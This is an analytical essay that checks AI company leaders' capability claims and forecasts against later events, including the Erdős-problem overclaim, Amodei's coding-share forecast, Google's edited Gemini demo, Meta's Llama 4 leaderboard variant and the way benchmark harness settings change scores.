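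Hundreds of millions of people could test GPT-5 within hours of its release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* collected examples from users. GPT-5 failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79), and some programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better on tasks attempted in one go. A broken router was part of the reason. OpenAI had built it to send easy questions to a quick version of GPT-5 and hard ones to a version that reasons for longer, but it failed for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

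The livestream also included a bar chart that gave a lower score a taller bar. Altman called this a "mega chart screwup", according to KnowTechie. He blamed tired staff working late. The charts in the written announcement were correct, so this looks like carelessness rather than an attempt to mislead.

The angriest users were upset that OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice, not about test scores. Many people had grown attached to the warm manner of one of those models, GPT-4o. "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning," one user wrote on Reddit, as quoted in Roytburg (2025), *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-4o back the next day. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history, but judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's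 earlier models at coding, creative writing and other tasks.

GPT-5 therefore disappointed people mainly because they had expected more, as one researcher told Krietzberg (2025) on launch day in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*. Altman's boasts had raised the standard, and so had OpenAI's gradual releases. Altman had told Fridman that AI and surprise don't go together, and that other important releases would come before GPT-5. By August 2025 users already had o1 and o3, so much of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 was not new to them.

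A week after the launch, on 14 August, Altman and other executives had dinner with about ten reporters in San Francisco. He said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout". He agreed that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but in the same answer called it the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He did not withdraw the PhD comparison. He told the reporters, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", because OpenAI lacked the computers. He also said that API revenue had roughly doubled in the first 48 hours, and that he expected the company to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres. He conceded that OpenAI had managed a product change badly and that investors were too excited in general, but he kept the claims that mattered for raising money.

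### Whether his tone follows OpenAI's calendar

The table lists Altman's main remarks alongside what OpenAI was doing at the time. It shows whether he was lowering or raising expectations, not whether the evidence supported what he said.

| Date | Remark | Expectations | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | GPT-3 hype "way too much" | Lowered | Free private trial of the API |
| 10 December 2022 | ChatGPT "incredibly limited" | Lowered | Ten days after launch |
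| January 2023 | "Begging to be disappointed" | Lowered | New Microsoft investment announced on 23 January; GPT-4 two months away |
| March 2024 | GPT-4 "kind of sucks" | Lowered for GPT-4, raised for GPT-5 | Two weeks after Anthropic's Claude 3 |
| 23 September 2024 | "A few thousand days" | Raised | Nine days before a $6.6 billion funding round |
| Early January 2025 | "Confident we know how to build AGI" | Raised | Weeks after the o3 announcement |
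| 20 January 2025 | Cut expectations "100x" | Lowered | One day before the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan |
| 19 July 2025 | GPT-5 is not the olympiad model | Lowered for GPT-5, raised for later models | Under three weeks before launch |
| 6–7 August 2025 | "PhD-level expert" | Raised | Launch; talks on a share sale at $500 billion |
| 14 August 2025 | Investors "overexcited" | Lowered for the market | The same share sale talks |

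Altman did not consistently sound boldest just before each deal, as he should have if he talked up his models to raise money. He did in September 2024, but in January 2023 he played them down in the same month that Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment. In January 2025 he told fans to calm down the day before announcing Stargate at the White House. In August 2025 he called investors overexcited while OpenAI, valued at $300 billion in its last round, was discussing a share sale at a valuation that Fortune (2025) reported as $500 billion. Large investors see company figures in private, so his posts on X may not matter to them, but in that case his public boasts would not help him much to raise money from them either.

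Product launches don't predict his tone much better. He was modest about ChatGPT and GPT-4 and boastful about GPT-5. Competition could explain the change, though the evidence comes from very few launches. In 2022 no rival chatbot was as famous as ChatGPT, but by GPT-5's launch the question was whether the model could win back an undisputed lead, according to Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025).

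The remarks match the rumours more closely. In July 2020, December 2022, January 2023 and January 2025, Altman lowered expectations when outsiders were crediting OpenAI with more than it had. Someone managing his credibility would do this, but so would an honest person who knew the truth and heard it exaggerated. Altman also tends to be hard on models people can already use and generous about those to come. Someone who sincerely believes in fast progress would talk like this, as would someone raising money for the next model. The main exception is the PhD comparison, which users discredited on their first day with the model.

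On the evidence so far, the timing of Altman's remarks is too loose to show that money drove what he said. OpenAI was nearly always launching something or raising money, at least from 2023. If such events came every four weeks, every date would lie within two weeks of one, and a match would not be evidence of a link. The remarks are also the ones the press found striking, out of a great many that Altman made. A proper test would require collecting all of them, having people score their tone without seeing the dates, and only then comparing the scores with the events.

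### The Erdős problems

Two months after the GPT-5 launch, another OpenAI executive made a claim that mathematicians could check the same day. It concerned the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left for others to solve. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 researchers found that GPT-5 was good at locating existing solutions to problems marked open, sometimes in old or obscure papers. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described one such find accurately. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, then reported that thousands of queries to GPT-5 had turned up solutions to 10 problems that were "listed as open", and significant partial progress on 11 others. For one of the 11, the model found later work that explained and fixed an error in Erdős's original paper. Kevin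 Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the sequence.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also criticized it. Both worked for competitors and had reason to welcome the mistake, but Bloom had no such interest, and his correction alone settles the matter. Weil deleted the post, and apologies followed, according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025).

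Weil's claim was inflated, since his own colleagues' posts contained the evidence against it. He probably read "listed as open" as "unsolved" and was too pleased to check. He is unlikely to have lied, because the owner of the website could refute the claim within hours. An executive who hopes for a breakthrough is more likely to misread an ordinary result as a great one than the reverse, so honest errors can still inflate a company's public statements. The post also obscured a real ability. Searching decades of papers, many with different terminology, is hard and useful work, and OpenAI could have had the credit for it.

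AI soon did what Weil had described. Over the following months, AI tools helped solve about 100 Erdős problems. Most of these solutions were again found in the literature, but in many cases the models combined known theorems into a proof that nobody had written down. MAA's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* reports that in 2026 an AI solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Within a year, these results had shown that critics were wrong to take Weil's blunder as a sign that such models could only look things up. In October 2025, though, Weil had no evidence that GPT-5 had solved anything new.

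## Forecasts by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, checked against events

Most of the lab leaders' statements about the future have no deadline, so few are as easy to check as Weil's claim. The table lists forecasts with deadlines, including two from people who expected slow progress or rated their own side's chances low.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
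| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2023 | AI that an hour's conversation can hardly tell from "a generally well-educated human" | 2026 | Met |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2023 | AGI within five to ten years | 2028–2033 | Open |
| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, November 2024 | AGI by 2026 | End of 2026 | Open, with under four weeks left |
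| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | True of some software firms, missed elsewhere |
| Amodei, 10 March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, the same day | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
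| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | 2026–2030 | Open, with no large effect on total employment |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI that produces novel insights | 2026 | Met |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI research "intern" | September 2026 | Unsettled |
| Yann LeCun, while at Meta | Human-level AI about a decade away | Mid-2030s | Open |
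| Lin Junyang, Alibaba, January 2026 | Under a 20% chance that a Chinese company leapfrogs the American leaders | 2029–2031 | Open |

### Ninety per cent of which code

Answering a question about jobs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and how. He did not say whose code he meant, and whether the forecast came true depends heavily on that.

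| Code counted | Share written by AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | About 40% | Autumn 2025 |
| Code that reaches production, everywhere | 20–25% | Autumn 2025 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 |
| Code merged by a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | October 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | October 2025 |
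| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 |

Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase. The two figures for code everywhere are weak because The Information got them by asking Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, whose answer drew on industry surveys and graded the forecast F. The October figures for Anthropic come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which relies on Amodei's remarks and private conversations with employees, not on a count. The May 2026 figure comes from Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits when Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

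The forecast was therefore badly wrong about programmers in general. It was closer for Anthropic, where the change Amodei expected within six months had not quite happened after fourteen. The share there rose from almost nothing to more than four-fifths in that time, so someone who had dismissed the forecast as hype in March 2025 would have been further off than Amodei was.

His later remarks are harder to excuse. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, and Amodei replied that it held on many teams, but "not uniformly". Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had "happened, at least at some places". An honest optimist could have made the March forecast, but the October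 statement was an inflated claim about his own company, where he could have looked up the number. In a post, Redwood Research worried less about the missed date than about his failure to admit it, since he had an incentive to imply both that he had been right and that AI was moving fast. It also defended him against the many people who misquoted the forecast by dropping the word "may" from its second half.

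Amodei told Patel that AI writing 90% of lines of code was "a very weak criterion". AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, so its share of lines can rise much faster than the amount of useful work. In the same interview, he estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

### Altman's agents and intern, and Musk's moving date

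Altman hedged his forecast about agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) with "may", and spoke only of the first ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that has two AI models check each verdict, grades the forecast as missed. That is fair for companies in general, but agents did change the output of software firms such as Anthropic in 2025. By September 2026, the site had settled five forecasts and graded four of them as missed. But it collects the loudest predictions, so we can't tell from this record how often lab leaders' ordinary forecasts are wrong.

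One of Altman's forecasts was also clearly right. In June 2025 he predicted that AI systems would produce novel insights in 2026, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. The solution of Erdős's unit distance problem in 2026 meets that standard on any reasonable reading, though the standard sounds subjective.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028, though he added that the company might "totally fail". He gave no test for success or failure, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI met the intern goal. The most relevant evidence is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data OpenAI published on how long a task its models can handle in the company's real work. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) were 33 times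 longer than OpenAI's own measurement at an 80% success rate. The figure for Google was 41. This is evidence against the view that the intern can work alone for weeks, but human interns also mostly do short tasks under supervision.

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and that November he gave a new date, saying AGI would arrive by 2026. At the end of 2025, no system was better than people across the board, as Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* notes. According to *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), from the anonymous and hostile blog Intelligibberish, he has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running.

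### "Powerful AI" and Hassabis's AGI dates

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official forecast date for AGI.

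In the same month, Amodei gave a later forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, with caveats that the forecast given to the government lacked. He expected such models in "another two years, three years, maybe four", or between March 2027 and March 2029, and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. He also said that progress might stop within months and that people would then laugh at him for a decade.

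A year later his dates had barely changed, but he was more precise about his doubts. He told Patel that he was 90% sure of reaching powerful AI within ten years, while the guess of one to three years was "more like a 50/50 thing". For 2026 or 2027 he had "a hunch", which could be off by a year or two. Patel asked why, if he believed this, Anthropic did not buy as many computers as it could. Amodei said companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead, and if he bought for $1 trillion of revenue in 2027 and got $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He was fairly sure about the technology, but thought the trillions in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later. Spending is better evidence of what a company believes than an interview, because it puts money at risk. Anthropic's spending fits his caution about revenue, but is weaker evidence of his view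 of the technology.

The deadline in Anthropic's letter has not passed. Amodei offered his own test when he told Patel that everyone in Washington would know if the "country of geniuses" existed.

Hassabis has moved his date for AGI earlier, whereas Musk has moved his later. In 2023, Inhumain records, Hassabis gave five to ten years, or 2028 to 2033. By 2025 he was saying that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. By October 2026 he reportedly expected it within two to three years, or in 2028 or 2029. All these dates fall inside his first range, and the wait he described grew shorter for most of that time. None of these dates has arrived, so his consistency is a reason to take him seriously but not yet evidence that he is right.

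### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

The widest comparison of lab leaders with other forecasters is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, including on AI safety. In October 2026 he reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI specialists came closer but also guessed low. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, though not by much.

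| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
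| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The METR time horizon, named after the research group that measures it, is the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Annualised revenue is recent income scaled up to a full year.

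Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium list, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result formally and validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

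Todd gives two reasons why he forecast too little progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first rise and expects a score of 10% to reach only 12% will guess far too low.

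His rule of thumb for the company leaders is that whatever they said would happen in six months would happen in six to 18. Amodei's forecast about code fits, since it took at least fourteen months when measured by merged code. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario written in 2025 by independent forecasters, which had AI advancing about as quickly as the boldest lab leaders expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, first estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At that speed, a development that the scenario placed six months ahead takes eight months. Todd puts the pace at 70–90%.

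There are several reasons not to rely heavily on his ranking. Most of his examples are tests of ability or company revenue, which all rose because the same models improved faster than expected, so five misses in the same direction are closer to one surprise than to five. Lab leaders also choose what to forecast in their interviews, while members of a forecasting panel answer the questions they are given, so their records are not directly comparable. And a rule that allows up to three times the stated delay is hard to fail. In April 2024, Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human within 20 months. Thirty-two months have now passed, and the rule would not count the forecast as a miss until 2029.

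Todd also has a stake in the result. He writes a newsletter about AGI, and he would like to have been right in March 2025, when he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Many readers accused him of falling for the hype of AI chief executives. In his favour, he lists his own mistakes with numbers, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may turn out too high.

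### Forecasters with less to sell

Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about 2025. Most were early in their careers and worried about AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They shared much of the lab leaders' outlook, but few had a company to promote.

They forecast AI systems' scores on tests of ability well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1, and the result was 1.13. They were too high on one programming test, forecasting 88% against a result of 80.9%, and too low on a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62% against 82%. The "almost everyone" in Todd's title therefore leaves out a group who expected fast progress and were roughly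 right. Their record also weakens the suspicion that bold forecasts about capability can only be sales talk, because people without a sales motive made similar forecasts and were about right.

AI researchers, most of whom don't lead companies, have forecast much slower progress in surveys than the lab leaders have. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey of 352 researchers and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. Researchers' forecasts looked balanced until about the time language models' progress became hard to ignore, and then lagged behind it.

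### Abilities arrived before their effects

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within about three years people would struggle to tell an AI system from a well-educated human over an hour of conversation. Patel said in 2026 that this had come true. But he had assumed that such a system would also be able to automate large parts of office work, and it had not done so.

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who then worked part-time at Google, made the classic version of this mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. The number of US radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to figures that the AI Forecast Ledger quotes, and hospitals are still short of them. His forecast about jobs would have been wrong even if AI had surpassed radiologists at reading scans.

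In the spring of 2025, Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. By July, an interviewer was opening with the forecast (The Singju Post, 2025). It cannot be called wrong yet, because the range ends in 2030. Todd wrote in October 2026 that, as he and most forecasters had expected, large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared. Overall figures can hide losses among young office workers, but not an unemployment rate of 10%.

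Software development shows this gap on a small scale. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October 2026 study, reported by Ars Technica, in which AI agents helped developers write more code but not ship more software. Amodei explained to Patel why adoption takes time, using the example of a large company that wants to buy Claude Code. Lawyers have to approve it, security staff have to check it, and managers have to plan how to introduce it to thousands of developers. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

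Company revenue is a large exception, having grown faster than forecast. The forecasters in the Epoch AI analysis expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters' estimates for 2026 were also too low. *AI 2027* gave the largest AI company $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Revenue can grow this quickly while employment changes little because it is still small compared with global wages. Patel put those at more than $50 trillion a year, and $100 billion is 0.2% of that. A lab leader can therefore be right that demand is growing rapidly but wrong that AI will soon replace customers' office workers.

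### Leaders who forecast slow progress

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found his own company, has long been more skeptical, arguing that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. The AI Forecast Ledger lists as pending his estimate that human-level intelligence was a decade away. He made an earlier, more specific claim in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the model became. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots could answer such questions. LeCun underestimated progress as much as Musk overestimated it, and he also had something to gain, because he was promoting a rival line of research.

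Some heads of Chinese labs rated their chances low. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20% chance that any Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI and Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs in the next three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap with the American labs might be widening. His company's shares had begun trading in Hong Kong that same week, so he risked more by saying this than Lin did. Both also had a reason to sound pessimistic, since Chinese labs were short of advanced chips and wanted help from their government.

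Nine months later the gap looked narrow. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 55 in October 2026 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It was behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored 53. American labs released stronger models again in November. Lin's estimate covered the period until at least 2029 and concerned overtaking through fundamental breakthroughs, a higher bar than one good score. But anyone who took Tang's warning as a forecast for 2026 would have expected Moonshot to be much further behind.

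## Gemini's demonstration video and Llama 4's leaderboard score

Most of those forecasts will take years to settle, but outsiders can often check a capability claim much sooner. Google made such a claim in December 2023 and Meta made one in April 2025, and outsiders showed within days that both were misleading. Both companies had disclosed part of the truth in the small print.

### The Gemini video

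Google launched Gemini, its rival to OpenAI's GPT-4, with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person speaks to the model while showing it drawings, objects and hand movements, and Gemini seems to watch, listen and answer in real time. The video had 1.6 million YouTube views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

Google told Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", so Gemini had not heard or watched anything live. Deseret News (2023) quoted Olson explaining that the voice was reading out prompts that people had given Gemini along with still images. To do what the video appeared to show, a system has to understand speech, follow moving pictures, notice which moments matter and reply without a pause. Google's staff did much of this work when they picked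 the frames and typed the questions, so Gemini only had to interpret a picture with a question attached.

The video's description disclosed that Google had sped up the responses, but not that the model had received no voice or video. Google's *How it's Made* (2023), a post for software developers published at the same time, described the prompts as combinations of images and text. Viewers who read only the video's description could not have worked out how Google had made the video.

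Google's executives defended the video. On 7 December Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, wrote that he was happy to see the interest in it and pointed to the developer post, according to Android Authority. Four days later Sissie Hsiao, the vice-president in charge of Google's chatbot Bard, told a conference that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened parts of it, Fortune (2023) reported. She was right about the prompts and responses, but the live conversation viewers thought they were watching never happened. The video inflated Gemini's abilities, and the people who made it knew how it did so.

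After Vinyals replied to the critics, The Decoder (2023) judged that Gemini did have the underlying abilities, which was no surprise because GPT-4 could already interpret images. But Google had staged the live conversation, which was the part that made Gemini seem ahead of OpenAI.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 as a family of models that anyone could download. Meta's launch post, which Willison reproduced, praised the mid-sized model, Maverick, for its performance relative to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. That rating put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

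Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and people could download only a different, public version. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Voters' taste for long, neatly formatted answers explains some of the difference. The experimental version fell from second to fifth under LMArena's "style control", which adjusts for length and formatting, The Decoder reported. It still ranked far above the public version, so the two probably differed in more than length and formatting.

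LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 8 April, it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters, and that it was changing its rules. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not explicitly forbid customised versions and that Meta had entered the model with "Experimental" in its name. Meta did not say that the public version would perform differently. The company replied that it experimented with many versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open one. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on the test questions.

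In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun's account does not contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can use several models without training any of them on the test questions. The practice is still misleading, because readers assume that a single model earned all the scores in a launch post.

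LeCun was not neutral, since he had a rival approach to promote and, in the same interview, called Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had put above him, "young" and "inexperienced". But the public ranking had already confirmed his main point about Llama 4 nine months before the interview.

### Choosing the comparison

A company can also mislead with accurate scores for a model it sells, most simply by comparing it with a weak competitor. In March 2024, Anthropic claimed that Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4, citing scores such as 50.45% against 35.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 84.9% against 67% on HumanEval, a programming test. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the GPT-4 figures came from OpenAI's announcement a year earlier. OpenAI had since replaced that model with GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half the tests that both had taken.

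Anthropic did include a footnote saying that researchers at Microsoft had reported higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps because of better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that they had used GPT-4 Turbo, with no special prompts. He does not accuse Anthropic of deceit, and writes that using the published figures was reasonable. From his own use, he thought Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time, so the flawed comparison led to roughly the right conclusion.

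OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it reported 88.7% for GPT-4o, which had worked through each question step by step, while the other models in the chart had answered directly. When GPT-4o also answered directly, it scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption disclosed GPT-4o's method but, Chan writes, obscured the fact that the other models had been tested differently. OpenAI also reported only six of the ten standard tests in Anthropic's announcement, and Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the other four.

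Labs can make similar choices to make a model look weaker when that suits them. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, dividing the task into five stages from finding an idea to releasing the agent. Experts with GPT-4 did better than those without it at all five stages, and students did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated experiments, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that adding them together gives a significant result. Correcting for multiple tests is normal practice, so OpenAI could defend its choice, but it made GPT-4 look safer.

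### Submitting many versions and publishing the best

LMArena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. This raises the published score even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on chance. Suppose a company enters ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1,300, and chance gives the measured ratings a standard deviation of about 20 points. The highest of the ten will average about 1,331, so a company that publishes only that score gains about 31 points on average without improving the model.

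Real versions also differ in training and style, so their ratings spread further apart and the best one stands out more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found in a simulation that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against its rival, so a gain of that size can move a model up many places on a leaderboard with close scores. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found that a company could gain even from identical or nearly identical versions.

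LMArena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which one model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. The formula assumes that the results are an unbiased sample, and a company that withdraws its weaker entries breaks that assumption. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the researchers studied. In April 2025, Mowshowitz's newsletter included a comment from a reader who suspected that Meta had entered seven or more prototypes of Llama 4.

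Testing several versions of a model and releasing the best one is ordinary product development. If a company does this, part of the winner's gain in score is real and the rest is luck. Meta released a different version of Maverick from the one that earned the leaderboard score, so people who downloaded it did not get the real part of the gain.

### Choosing the test setup

The largest gaps now come from the software around the model, called a harness, which determines what the model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. The best example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games made by the ARC Prize foundation. Players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves, and the score depends on how few moves they need compared with people.

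OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, though it had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of deleting the oldest moves, as it does in ChatGPT, the score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

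ARC Prize replied that it used the same harness for every company to make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was running both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one setup compares models under identical conditions, while the other tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Faisal (2026) gives the later results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

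| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | not given | 81.2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points under the standard setup, but an advertisement quoting the adapted score would show a perfect result for OpenAI. The setup also affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The model scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, with the adapted setup, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one.

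Both figures are accurate. ChatGPT users get a model that remembers its reasoning, so the adapted score better reflects what they will experience. The adapted run of GPT-6 Astra also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the standard run. But the opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the 99.9% without mentioning the setup. People then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The fair comparison was between 7.8% and 62.7%, both from the standard harness, which is an eightfold rise. ARC Prize said on the same page as the scores that it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

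### Why companies make claims that outsiders can refute

A company trying to fool experts would not have published the evidence against itself. Google described its method in a post, Meta called its model experimental, and Anthropic and OpenAI added a footnote and a caption. These disclosures are consistent with a deliberate plan to impress the many people who see only the headline while keeping an answer ready for the few who check. They also fit a less deliberate process in which one team edits a video, another chooses the settings, and the marketing staff copy the highest number.

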